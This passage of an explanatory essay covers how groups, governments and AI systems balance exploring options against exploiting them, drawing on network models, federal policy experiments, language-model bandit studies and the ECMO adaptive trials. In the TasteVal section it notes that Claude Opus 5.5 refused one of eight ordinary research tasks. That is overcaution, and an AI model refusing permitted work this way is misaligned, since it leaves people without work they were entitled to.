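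The new treatment is better, but both trials give a discouraging result. Each trial has a 0.4 probability of doing so if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Once all four researchers know both results, Bayes' rule lowers their confidence to 18, 30, 32 and 46 percent. Nobody tries the new treatment again, and further use of the old one cannot reveal the mistake. The probability of this outcome is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the fourth researcher had known only her own result, she would have remained 56 percent confident and run another trial.

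Zollman then simulated groups of different sizes in three arrangements. In a cycle, each person sees the results of two neighbours. A wheel adds a central person who exchanges results with everyone, and in a complete network everyone sees everyone's results. Over 10,000 runs for each size, people in a cycle agreed on the better treatment most often and people in a complete network least often, but people in a complete network agreed fastest. With more links, a run of unlucky results reaches more people at once. In a complete network of six, four times as many people changed treatment after disappointing results as in the most reliable network of that size.

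Stubbornness can have a similar effect. Suppose two councils expect a policy to succeed 60 percent of the time, but the first gives this belief the weight of 10 past trials and the second gives it the weight of 1,000. After 4 successes in 20 new trials, the first council's estimate falls to 33 percent and the second's only to 59 percent, so the second is likely to continue the policy. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) reviews later work in which Zollman found that either stubborn beliefs or sparse links can help a group, but that the two together slowed learning so much that the group behaved like one that never agrees.

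Communities benefit from what Zollman calls transient diversity, in which members follow different practices long enough to test the options and then come to agree. Once a community agrees on the better option, it has avoided a learning failure, but it no longer has a comparison group.

Zollman's historical example is peptic ulcer disease. In the nineteenth century, researchers proposed both acid and bacteria as causes. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but his method was unsuitable for detecting the spiral bacteria involved in the disease. On the usual account, his study led nearly everyone to drop the bacterial theory until the 1980s, when Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, the main cause of the disease.

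In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) dispute this account. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and 145 mentioned acid. Most researchers had apparently abandoned the bacterial theory already, so Palmer's widely read study can hardly be the reason. Radomski and colleagues add that the simulations ignore the many potential critics a widely read study has. They doubt that historians will easily find another case that fits the model.

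### When fewer links help

Even in the model, fewer links help only when the options are hard to tell apart. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment succeeds 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent, and each person treats 1,000 patients per round. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with other values. In groups of ten, the cycle's advantage over the complete network fell below two percentage points when the new treatment succeeded 51 percent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 percent.

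The cycle's advantage in accuracy also shrinks in larger groups, while its delay grows. With 100 people and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12 percent of runs and the cycle in all of them. The complete network took 20 rounds on average, compared with 1,977 for the cycle.

Fewer patients per round make the advantage larger, because small samples mislead more often. Towns may be in the range where the advantage matters. In the school example, the gap between tutoring and a longer day is about 0.4 times the standard deviation of one town's result. That ratio is about 0.06 in Zollman's original simulations and 0.6 when the new treatment succeeds 51 percent of the time. By this rough measure, towns that knew less about each other might be slightly more likely to settle on the better policy, though each round would take a school year.

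Exploration is a better remedy. Rosenstock and colleagues also examined a model by Kummerfeld and Zollman in which people usually choose the option with the best average so far, but try the other with a fixed probability. The cycle did better than the complete network when that probability was 5 percent, but worse when it was 35 percent. If enough people keep trying both options, a run of bad luck cannot end the trials, so wider sharing mainly spreads useful evidence. An authority that maintains a high minimum rate of exploration therefore has little reason to hide results from its towns.

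Wu and O'Connor reach a similar conclusion about scientific communities. They reject a general limit on communication because it wastes useful data and can divide a community into camps that never agree, but they accept temporary isolation as a check on errors. For instance, four teams in the Event Horizon Telescope project separately produced images of a black hole before comparing them. Wu and O'Connor also advise against encouraging stubbornness, which is hard to control and can prolong disputes. In one model, a dominant group ignores a marginalised group's results and so spends longer testing different options. This added variety does not justify the injustice, though the marginalised group learns from the extra trials and reaches the right answer more often, while the dominant group learns less well.

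They prefer that funding bodies support some less popular research directly. A funder could give most of its money to the leading approach, protect a few laboratories that pursue others, and compensate researchers who take on work with a lower chance of success. If experts disagree about what is promising, the funder could use a lottery that gives the favoured approaches better odds. A national education fund could do the same by paying, say, two towns to keep the longer school day.

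Funders still need to decide how much variety to fund. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, concludes that having more links is neither good nor bad in general. Variety helps with hard problems, but individuals may provide too little of it because they bear the burden of exploring while everyone shares the benefit.

### News from the edge of the network

In Zollman's model, researchers look for an answer that does not change. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2023) models communities that choose between two options when the better one changes from time to time. Communities with a strong link see each other's choices and results continuously, while those with a weak link see them only occasionally.

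At random moments, events determine afresh which option is better, with equal odds for each. About half of these events therefore leave the ranking as it was. Suppose they occur once every ten years on average. If a community compared the options ten years ago and chose the better one, the chance that its choice is still better is

½ + ½ × e^(−1) = 68 percent

After thirty years, the chance is 52.5 percent. It approaches 50 percent but never falls below it, so a community that wants the best immediate result has no reason to switch.

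Strongly linked communities all have the same information, so they all end up on the same option and learn nothing about the other. The only way out is a mistake. If one community uses the other option by accident, the rest see the result and switch if it is better. In the 2024 version of their paper, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that with strong links alone, the long-run share of communities on the better option is at most

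½ + ½ × ε/(λ + ε)

where λ is the rate at which the ranking is redrawn and ε is the rate of mistakes. Just after a redraw, any community has an even chance of being on the better option. If it is on the worse one, it needs a mistake to occur before the next redraw, which has probability ε/(λ + ε). With a redraw every ten years and one mistake per century, the limit is 54.5 percent, barely better than tossing a coin.

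Weak links to small communities can solve this problem. Suppose a large core of strongly linked communities uses tutoring, while some small communities with weak links to the core use a longer day. If the longer day becomes better, the core needs to hear from only one small community, because all the core's members learn the news at once. If such news arrives once a year on average, we can replace ε = 0.01 in the formula with 1. The core is then on the better option about 95 percent of the time, measured just before each redraw.

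That figure assumes that some small communities always use the other option. News also travels outwards, so about one small community a year discovers that its option is worse and gives it up. In this example, the ranking reverses every twenty years on average, so if only ten small communities used the worse option after a reversal, they would often all abandon it before it became better again. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the best network combines a large core with enough small communities to prevent this.

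Replacing strong links with weak ones does not help by itself. With only two communities, a weak link is worse than a strong one because it delays news without preserving useful variety. Communities may also ignore news because they benefit from doing what their neighbours do, for instance by sharing teaching materials. If that benefit is large enough, all of them stay with their first option even when they know the other is better, and they are on the better option exactly half the time.

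Dasaratha, Golub and Hak study a related problem, in which people estimate a changing quantity from private information and their neighbours' past estimates. Those estimates are most useful only when the neighbours' information is independent and also differs enough in kind, for example in accuracy.

The small communities in Acemoglu and colleagues' model unintentionally serve as a comparison group for the core, because they use the worse option without having heard that it is worse. If councils publish their results online, few will stay uninformed for long, so an allocator that wants such a group would have to assign it. The model may overstate how long communities remain stuck, since a real council would notice a fall in its own results, though it might not know whether the policy caused it.

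### Waiting for a neighbour to try

In the models so far, communities mostly choose whatever looks best at the time. A council that thinks ahead may see the value of a trial and still prefer a neighbour to run it.

Suppose two districts, each planning for the next two years, can replace their job-training scheme with a new one. Compared with the old scheme, the new one is equally likely to raise employment by four points or lower it by six, and its effect is the same in both districts. If either district tries it for a year, both learn which effect it has.

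In the first year, a trial loses an average of one point. In the second year, a district that knows the result adopts the new scheme only if it works, which adds ½ × 4 = 2 points on average. The table gives the expected total for each district, with District 1 first.

| | District 2 runs a trial | District 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| District 1 runs a trial | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| District 1 waits | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

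Each district would run the trial if it were alone, but does better if the other runs it. If neither knows what the other will do, the stable outcome is for each to run a trial with probability ½, because running one and waiting are then equally attractive. This leaves a 25 percent chance that neither district runs a trial. With ten districts, the same reasoning gives a 46 percent chance that none does, even though the result would help ten districts instead of two.

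Economists call this free-riding. It complicates the idea that states can serve as laboratories for the rest of the country, which the American judge Louis Brandeis expressed in 1932. Strumpf compares two regional governments that choose for themselves with a central government that must use the same policy in both regions. The central government takes into account that both regions benefit from what it learns, but it cannot run a trial in only one of them.

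Strumpf finds that the central government experiments more if and only if the policy's effects in the two regions are strongly and positively correlated, provided nobody expects the policy to be extremely good or bad. In the example, the effects are identical. A central government that tries the scheme in both districts loses two points in the first year and gains an average of four in the second, so it goes ahead.

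If the effects were unrelated, neither district could learn from the other, so each would run its own trial and gain one point on average. A central government would again lose two points in the first year, but it would keep the scheme only if it worked in both districts. The probability of that is ¼ and the gain would be eight points, so the average second-year gain would be two points, which would only offset the first-year loss.

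More experimentation is not always better. If the scheme has the same effect in both districts, a trial in both yields a total of two points, whereas a trial in just one would yield three. In other cases, a trial in one district would benefit the two overall, but neither the districts nor a central government that sets the same policy for both would run it. If a failed scheme lowered employment by ten points instead of six, a trial would lower employment by an average of three points. A district that ran it would lose one point overall, so neither would. A trial in both districts would lose six points and gain four, so the central government would not run one either. A trial in just one district would lose three points and gain four for the two together.

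An allocator that can assign different policies to different districts would run that trial. Strumpf assumes that a central government cannot do this, for legal and political reasons. Local governments often have powers that the centre may not override, and voters may block a plan that gives their region the least promising policy. He also notes that central policies in industrialised countries are almost always uniform.

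Free-riding can even increase variety when there are several new policies to try. A district learns more by testing a policy that its neighbour is not testing, so the two may test different policies without any agreement. A uniform central government can test only one policy at a time. Strumpf shows that, depending on how elections work, local politicians' hope of higher office can lead to fewer experiments.

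### Choosing what to test

Districts also choose how to design a policy, which affects how useful their results are to others. Callander and Harstad (2015), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, show that self-interested districts may make their policies too different. Suppose a rural district designs its job-training scheme around long bus journeys and seasonal farm work. A nearby city can't wait and copy that scheme, so it has more reason to run a trial of its own, and the rural district may learn something from it. If both districts tailor their schemes in this way, they experiment more but learn less from each other than they could.

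Callander and Harstad's remedy is to let districts experiment first and then have the central government impose a common policy. This creates a contest, because a district that runs no trial may have to accept its neighbour's policy, and a policy that also suits the neighbour is more likely to be adopted everywhere. Districts therefore have a reason to experiment, and to choose policies that are useful to others. China's government often does something similar, running local pilots before adopting a policy nationally. Imposing a common policy removes the comparison group, however, so the trials must run long enough for late effects to appear.

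Kollman, Miller and Page (2000) model states as searching in parallel for policy solutions. If one state finds an excellent programme, the others can copy it. As with islands in evolutionary search, states lose the advantage of searching in parallel if they copy each other before their searches are finished.

The two kinds of model give opposite results on how differences between states affect the case for decentralisation. According to Strumpf, Kollman and colleagues found in an earlier version that decentralisation works less well when states want different things. A solution that suits one state is then less useful to the rest. In Strumpf's own model, differences between regions favour decentralisation, because a region that cannot rely on its neighbour's result has more reason to run its own trial. Kollman and colleagues fix in advance how each government searches, so their states cannot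 decide to wait for others.

### Payments and withheld results

If a district loses by running a trial that benefits other districts, they can pay it to do so. In the example where a failed scheme loses ten points, the district that runs the trial loses one point overall and its neighbour gains two. Any payment worth between one and two points leaves both better off. With ten districts, the other nine would each gain two points and could split the payment, but each would prefer the rest to pay. A central fund avoids this second free-rider problem.

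Payments have to reward a proper trial of a policy, not just its adoption. A council that gets money for adopting an unpopular scheme may assign its weakest staff to it, which would make the scheme look worse than it is. If the money depends on good results, the council may exaggerate them. The fund may therefore need to measure the outcomes itself.

A central body can also encourage trials without paying districts, by controlling what they know. Bandit theorists call this hidden exploration. Suppose policy A is equally likely to add four points or nothing, and policy B is equally likely to add five points or subtract three. On average, A adds two points and B adds one, so the first district chooses A. If A adds four points and the result is public, no later district will choose B, even though B might add five.

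Now suppose only the central body sees the first result, and four more districts choose the following year. If A has added nothing, the central body recommends B to all four. If A has added four points, it recommends A to three of them and B to one that it picks at random. Every district knows this rule.

A district that receives a recommendation for B can calculate an 80 percent chance that A added nothing. It therefore expects 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points from A and one point from B, so it follows the advice. The central body always gets at least one trial of B. If B adds five points, every district can switch to it the next year.

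This works only if districts trust the central body and cannot see each other's results. Governments usually publish employment figures and test scores, so hidden exploration suits online platforms better than districts. It also puts one district in a difficult position, because when A has added four points, the central body recommends B to that district despite knowing that B is worse on present evidence.

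### What a single allocator gains and risks

An allocator that can assign different policies to different districts can start a trial without payments or secrecy. It can try a new scheme in one district, publish the result and count the benefit to all the others. It can also choose a design that suits many districts, keep a comparison group after most have switched, and prevent the districts from all waiting for another to try the scheme first.

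Central allocation also replaces many separate judgements with one. Suppose that after the disappointing first year of the longer school day, each council had a 20 percent chance of keeping it, perhaps because local teachers liked it. If twelve councils decided independently, the chance that at least one kept the longer day would be 93 percent. If a single authority with the same 20 percent chance of keeping it decided for all twelve towns, that chance would be only 20 percent.

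Councils that read the same reports and copy each other are not independent, so their true advantage is smaller. An authority can make up for this with an exploration floor, but the floor then depends on that authority's continued support. A single decision to save money or end an unpopular trial could remove it from every town at once.

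## Laboratory experiments with groups of people and AI agents

The results of simulations such as Zollman's depend on what the programmer assumes about copying. Experiments can show how readily people copy each other and whether AI systems drop a good option too soon.

### Groups of people

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, asked 144 students, working in groups of six, to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. On each trial, a student combined three ingredients and saw how well the result worked. Two of the 56 possible combinations unlocked a new ingredient, either A1 or B1, and each opened a path to better remedies. A1 led to A2 and A3, and B1 led to B2 and B3. Further progress required both A3 and B3, so a group that followed only one path got stuck.

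In twelve fully connected groups, every student saw, after each of the 72 trials, what the other five had made. Twelve partly connected groups started as three separate pairs, and halfway through, students began to visit other pairs for three trials at a time. Seven of the partly connected groups found both A3 and B3 and then combined them. None of the fully connected groups found both. If the arrangement made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 200 experiments.

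The fully connected groups did better at first. In almost 70 percent of cases, students adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery. This soon put the whole group on one path, and the high scores there discouraged anyone from starting over on the other path. On average, these groups made their best remedy after only 35 trials.

Separation did not always help. In three of the twelve partly connected groups, all three pairs took the same path. That is about the number expected by chance, since three pairs that each pick one of two paths at random will all agree a quarter of the time. In two other groups the pairs took different paths, but the visits came too early, and everyone moved to the path that was ahead before anyone had finished the other.

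Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, ran 256 web experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a two-dimensional map for the most rewarding position and shared their findings through one of eight networks. Groups did better when information spread quickly, even though the map had features that researchers expected to favour slow networks.

Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to the tasks. A player stuck on a low peak of the map can try any other position on the next turn, so one lucky guess can reveal a higher peak to the whole group. In the virus task, no single guess leads from A3 to B3, because a player must first discover B1 and B2, which both score lower than A3. An authority is like a player on the map if it can replace tutoring with an equally good longer school day in one summer. If schools need years to learn how to use the extra hours, the authority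 is more like the students in the virus task, and towns that start late will look bad for a long time.

The way people copy also affects how well a group performs. In *Social Learning Strategies Modify the Effect of Network Structure on Group Performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) simulated ten networks and found that either fast or slow networks could perform better, depending on the rule individuals used to learn from others. The timing of copying may matter more than the number of links. In another simulation, *Copy or Collaborate?*, group members first work on new solutions together and later copy the best one. One round of joint work before copying is enough for a fully connected group to do better than one linked in a line.

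Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of Network Structure on Collective Learning*, later ran data science competitions, a more realistic task. In every trial, the groups with slower networks found better solutions. This supports Derex and Boyd's finding, although a data science problem still has a fixed answer that a computer can score at once.

The virus task also leaves out the random variation in results that misled the authority with the twelve towns. A given remedy always got the same score, so no group could abandon a good one because of an unlucky result. The experiment therefore tests whether copying removes useful variety, but not how people respond to noisy evidence. Students waited 25 seconds for each score and earned about 15 euros for the session, so they lost very little by trying a bad remedy.

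### Language models in bandit problems

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, described five buttons to a language model, listed the results so far and asked which button to press next. One button gave a reward 60 percent of the time and the others 40 percent. In more than 60 percent of 20 runs of 500 rounds each, OpenAI's GPT-4, given the plainest prompt, pressed the best button only a few times and then stopped choosing it.

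In five of ten shorter runs of 100 rounds, GPT-4 never pressed the best button during the second half. The same failure occurred in 48 percent of simulated runs with a greedy rule and 2 percent with the optimistic rule UCB. GPT-4 pressed the button with the best average so far in only about half of all rounds, so it was not simply greedy.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried ten ways of prompting GPT-4. With seven of them, it stopped pressing the best button in at least some runs. Two others asked for a probability for each button, and GPT-4 then kept pressing all five about equally often, which avoids premature convergence but makes little use of what it has learned. The only prompt that worked well included a hint to explore, the average result for each button and a request for step-by-step reasoning. In 40 runs of 200 rounds, GPT-4 failed 3 percent of the time with this prompt, compared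 with 12 percent when the prompt listed the raw results instead of averages.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) examined why such failures occur, using three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. With ten buttons and 50 rounds, the two larger models tried only 65 percent of the buttons on average, and almost no new ones after the first ten rounds. With twenty buttons, the largest models tried 45 percent. The smallest model often repeated whichever button appeared most frequently in its history, even if that button gave low rewards.

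The failure came mainly from not acting on correct calculations. Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to work out UCB's value for every button and then act on the result. In its reasoning, the model identified the right button 87 percent of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21 percent of the time and usually pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

The most effective remedy was to force exploration by having a fixed rule try every button once before the model took over. The largest model then came close to UCB's performance, but 50 rounds are too few to show whether it would later get stuck, as a greedy rule can after trying each option once.

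Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes, helped less. It raised the share of buttons that the smallest model tried by 12 percentage points. Adding a reward during training for trying each new button increased the share further, from 50 to 70 percent.

Training can also reduce exploration. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measured how much of a simulated environment models discover when they have no task to complete. Qwen3-4B, a small model, discovered 18.8 percent of the environment after reinforcement learning on specific tasks, down from 28.5 percent before. The results probably differ because exploration raised the reward in the button problem, whereas a model rewarded for finishing a task gains less from exploring.

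### Newer models

GPT-4 and Gemma 2 are far behind today's models, so these failure rates are a poor guide to what a current system would do. Studies from 2026 still report early commitment, though some test small models. *Failing to Explore* (2026) found that simple explore-then-exploit rules beat language models at every budget it tested. In its detailed example, a small Qwen model made most of its guesses near the first peak it found. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an AI agent could delegate work to one of two other agents in each of 50 rounds. In most runs, it chose the same partner almost every time after the first few rounds, and in many of those runs that was the worse partner.

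Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, tested stronger models on a task that is closer to choosing policies because the models had to propose the options themselves. The task imitates a laboratory's search for a good protein among 160,000 candidates, most of which do not work. An agent has 60 noisy measurements, four per round, and can use each one to test a new candidate or retest an old one. At the end it names a single winner.

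Karim and Keon compared five models against a simple guessing rule, which tries small changes to its best candidate and re-tests that candidate a fixed number of times per round. The table gives results for an artificial problem and for real data on the protein GB1. The best possible score is 8.76 on both.

| | Re-tests, artificial problem | Final score | Re-tests, GB1 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
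| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

Three models kept re-testing the same few candidates, like an authority that keeps repeating the same pilot. On GB1, Gemini 2.5 Flash measured an average of 3.9 different candidates per campaign, and DeepSeek V3.1 only 2.4. Caution about noise does not explain the re-testing, since all three still used at least half of their measurements on re-tests when every reading was exact. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake, like an authority that moves every town to tutoring after one good result. In 78 percent of its campaigns on the artificial problem, it had measured its final choice only once.

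A summary of past results, which had helped GPT-4 with the buttons, changed the share of re-tests by at most five percentage points. A list of ten untried candidates did help the three models, and it improved the final scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 on GB1 by more than three points. In the button problem every option is named in advance, but here the models seem to have run out of new ideas worth testing. An authority that keeps its current policy because it lacks proposals would have the same difficulty.

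The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because Karim and Keon chose the guessing rule's number of re-tests after seeing which number worked best. The differences in score on the artificial problem are also small, and GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well as the rule on GB1. More importantly, the models had no tools, whereas an AI that assigns policies could write a bandit algorithm and use it to set how many communities get each option. Karim and Keon also trained a small program that beat all five models on the artificial problem, so a good rule for dividing trials need not come from the language model.

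### Choosing informative experiments

The best AI models now do better than human experts at choosing experiments in AI research, as measured by *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). *TasteVal* used eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data. The model under test decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a fixed AI agent wrote the code. Each attempt could use 40 hours of computing on one chip. The standard for each task was the best human attempt, from a pool of 24 experts with at least two assigned to each task.

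Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An efficiency of 2 means a model needs 10 hours of computing to reach a score the expert reached in 20. GPT-4's efficiency was 0.03, and since December 2025 the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months. The estimate for any single model is rough, because results differed greatly between the eight tasks and Opus 5.5 refused one of them.

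In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts began by measuring how much results vary when nothing changes, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to luck, even though its efficiency was close to 1.7. An authority with the same habit would see tutoring's three-point lead and not check how much results differ between towns with the same policy.

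TasteVal also gives the model a clear measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. An AI that governs would often have to devise its own measure and could choose a bad one.

Even with a good measure, choosing informative experiments is a different skill from keeping an apparently worse option in use for years. TasteVal scores only the final submission, so a failed experiment has no penalty beyond the computing time it uses. Dropping weak ideas quickly is therefore part of being efficient. In the example of the twenty communities, where policy A's harm appears only in year 12, another year of policy B soon adds almost nothing to what the authority knows about A's early lead. A researcher judged on efficiency would have good reason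 to end the comparison before it became most informative.

A researcher who drops a training method too early can usually run it again the next day and get much the same result. The authority cannot repeat year 12 with three communities on B, because it would have had to keep them on B for the previous nine years, while their residents could ask to be moved to A. The experiments did not reproduce this pressure, since no student had to live with a weak remedy for nine years and the models chose between buttons, with no residents to complain.

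## Trials that shift assignment as results arrive

From 1982 to 1984, doctors at the University of Michigan used a rule much like a bandit algorithm to assign treatment to newborns with failing lungs. They compared standard care, mainly a ventilator and drugs, with extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a pump passes the baby's blood through an artificial lung and back into the body. The doctors wanted a randomised trial, but they expected at least 80 percent of such infants to die on standard care and were reluctant to withhold ECMO from half of them (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985, *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*).

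### One infant on standard care

Their rule, called randomized play-the-winner, works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for ECMO and one for standard care. A random draw decides each infant's treatment, and the ball goes back. The urn then gains another ball for that treatment if the infant survives, or one for the other treatment if the infant dies.

| Infant | ECMO balls | Standard-care balls | Chance of ECMO | Treatment | Outcome |
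|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | ECMO | Survived |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | Standard care | Died |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3/4 | ECMO | Survived |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4/5 | ECMO | Survived |
| … | … | … | … | ECMO | Survived |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 10/11 | ECMO | Survived |
| 11 and 12 | – | – | No draw | ECMO | Survived |

The draws ended after the tenth infant because the urn had gained ten ECMO balls, the limit the doctors had set in advance. After the second infant died, the chance that the next eight would all draw ECMO was 3/4 × 4/5 × … × 10/11 = 3/11, or 27 percent.

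The design made such a lopsided trial fairly likely. If every infant on ECMO survives and every infant on standard care dies, each outcome adds an ECMO ball, and standard care keeps only the one ball it started with. The chance that ten draws assign at most one infant to standard care is then 36 percent. Starting with three balls of each kind would have lowered it to 13 percent. Bartlett and colleagues later wrote that starting with two or three pairs of balls would have been better.

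The investigators nevertheless concluded that ECMO improves survival. Their calculation assumed that 90 percent of such infants die on standard care, a figure taken from earlier patients. Critics doubted that one infant could confirm that figure, especially since this infant was the sickest in the trial. Another hospital had also reported that all 15 of its infants with a similar condition survived on a modified form of ventilation.

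Because only one infant received standard care, the strength of the evidence depends heavily on the method of analysis. Begg (1990), in *On Inferences from Wei Biased Coin Design for Clinical-Trials*, lists p-values from 0.001 to 0.62 for the same twelve infants. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to ECMO if the treatments were equally good. An analysis that ignores the urn can give 0.001. Another standard test gives 0.083, the one-in-twelve chance that the only death would fall on the only infant on standard care.

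The highest value, 0.62, comes from holding the order of deaths and survivals fixed. This assumes that the second infant would have died on either treatment and the others would all have lived. If the second infant had received ECMO, the death would have added a ball for standard care, and more infants would probably have received standard care. Among possible trials with exactly one infant on standard care, that infant is therefore the second one 62 percent of the time.

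The urn's assignment odds also depended only on early survival. Three of the eleven infants who survived on ECMO died later, one after bleeding in the brain during treatment and two with congenital conditions. Nobody could say whether standard care would have led to fewer late deaths, because the only infant who received it had already died.

### The Harvard and British trials

Doctors at two Harvard hospitals considered this evidence too weak to justify routine use of ECMO. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, describes the trial they ran from 1986 to 1988. It assigned infants in equal numbers to ECMO and standard care until four had died on either treatment, then gave all later infants the other. Four of ten infants died on standard care and none of nine on ECMO. The next 20 infants all received ECMO, and 19 survived.

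The infants on standard care did much better than similar infants at the same hospitals in 1982 and 1983, when 11 of 13 died. Ware suspects that this earlier death rate was too high, because the doctors had searched their records for a group with high mortality. The difference could also be due to chance, but an allocator that used only those records might have estimated that ECMO saved 85 percent of infants instead of 40 percent.

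The last 20 infants had no comparison group. Fifteen of them came from other hospitals, compared with five of the ten infants who received standard care in the first phase. Four of those five died, while all five born at the Harvard hospitals survived. At these rates, 12 of the last 20 infants would have died on standard care, or 60 percent instead of the 40 percent who died on it in the first phase. Comparing the last 20 with the earlier infants on standard care may therefore understate the benefit of ECMO, although rates based on ten infants are very uncertain.

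Ware calculated from the first 19 infants that the probability of ECMO being worse was at most 1 percent. The statistician Don Berry replied that the evidence had been sufficient before the Harvard trial began. British doctors still considered the question open in 1993, when the UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group began randomly assigning infants from 55 hospitals to ECMO or standard care. *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group, 1996) reports that 30 of the 93 infants in the ECMO group died, compared with 54 of the 92 on standard care. The steering committee stopped recruitment early because ECMO's advantage was clear.

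If infants on standard care had died at the same rate as the ECMO group, about 24 fewer of them would have died. But the larger comparison group gave a more realistic picture of ECMO's effect. About a third of the infants in the British ECMO group died, whereas all eleven in the Michigan ECMO group survived to leave hospital. One possible reason for the difference is that 16 percent of the British group never received ECMO.

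The British doctors could also follow both groups for years. According to Cochrane's *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants*, a review of all four randomised trials, the risk of death or severe disability by age seven was 36 percent lower in the ECMO group, so ECMO's early advantage had lasted.

The Michigan urn had favoured the better treatment, but the trial convinced too few people. American hospitals adopted ECMO quickly, but Macrae and Field (2016), in *Our study 20 years on*, write that the poor quality of the two early American trials held back its wider spread.

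### Thompson sampling and exploration sampling

Thompson sampling assigns each option with the current probability that it is the best, and it shifts assignments even faster than the Michigan urn did. It keeps a probability distribution for each option's success rate. For each new person, it draws one value at random from every distribution and assigns the option with the highest value. An option with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces the highest value even if its average is low.

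If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, the results for the first two Michigan infants imply a 5/6 probability that ECMO is better. Thompson sampling would therefore have had an 83 percent chance of assigning the third infant to ECMO, compared with 75 percent for the urn. The chance that infants 3 to 10 would all get ECMO would have been 60 percent under Thompson sampling, rather than the urn's 27 percent.

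This suits an allocator that cares mainly about the people in the trial. Kasy and Sautmann (2021), in *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice*, consider a government that wants to pick the best of several policies at the end. Their method, exploration sampling, moves assignments from the leading option to its closest rivals. If p(d) is the probability that option d is the best, its share of the next batch is

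q(d) = p(d) × [1 − p(d)] / Σ p(j) × [1 − p(j)]

where the sum runs over all options j. If three options have probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 percent, their shares are 48, 38 and 14 percent. No option ever gets more than half. With only two options, each always gets exactly half, so the twelve towns would stay divided six and six, as in an ordinary trial.

Kasy and Sautmann simulated exploration sampling with data from three published experiments in development economics. With ten batches, it picked the best option 99 percent of the time in the easiest case, compared with 93 percent for equal groups, and 59 percent of the time in the hardest case, compared with 53 percent. With only two batches, the figures for the hardest case were 57 and 53 percent, so even one adjustment helped. Thompson sampling chose almost as well and was better for the participants.

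Kasy and Sautmann originally claimed that their rule's expected policy regret shrinks at a particular exponential rate, the best possible for rules that end up giving half of all assignments to the best option. *Policy Choice and Best Arm Identification* gives a counterexample in which no rule reaches that rate. The simulations don't depend on the theorem, which Kasy and Sautmann (2021) restated in *Correction regarding “Adaptive treatment assignment in experiments for policy choice”*.

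They also tried the method in India with Precision Agriculture for Development, an organisation that advises farmers by phone and wanted to know how to get more rice farmers to answer five enrolment questions. The trial compared calls at 10 am and 6:30 pm, each with no text message beforehand, a message an hour earlier or a message a day earlier. It covered 10,000 phone numbers in 17 batches, one about every two days.

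A morning call an hour after a text message had the highest completion rate. The method assigned 3,931 numbers to this option, and 19.3 percent of those farmers completed the questions. An evening call without a message had the lowest rate, 14.5 percent, and was assigned only 366 numbers. Kasy and Sautmann estimate that the trial achieved an 18.0 percent completion rate overall, compared with 17.2 percent for equal groups, or about 90 extra completed calls. The morning call with a message still had only a 75 percent probability of being the best option, but choosing the runner-up by mistake would lower the completion rate only slightly.

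### Job-search help in Jordan

A phone call succeeds or fails within minutes, whereas help with finding work can take months to have an effect. Caria, Gordon and colleagues tested such help on 1,663 Syrian refugees and 2,107 Jordanians in 2019 (*An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment*). One group received a cash grant of 65 dinars, about $92. A second learned about job interviews and workers' rights, and a third received a planning calendar and reminders. A comparison group got only the small payment and leaflet that everyone received.

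Caria and colleagues wanted to help participants but also to measure every programme's effect. Their tempered Thompson algorithm assigns option d with probability

(1 − γ) × p(d) + γ/k

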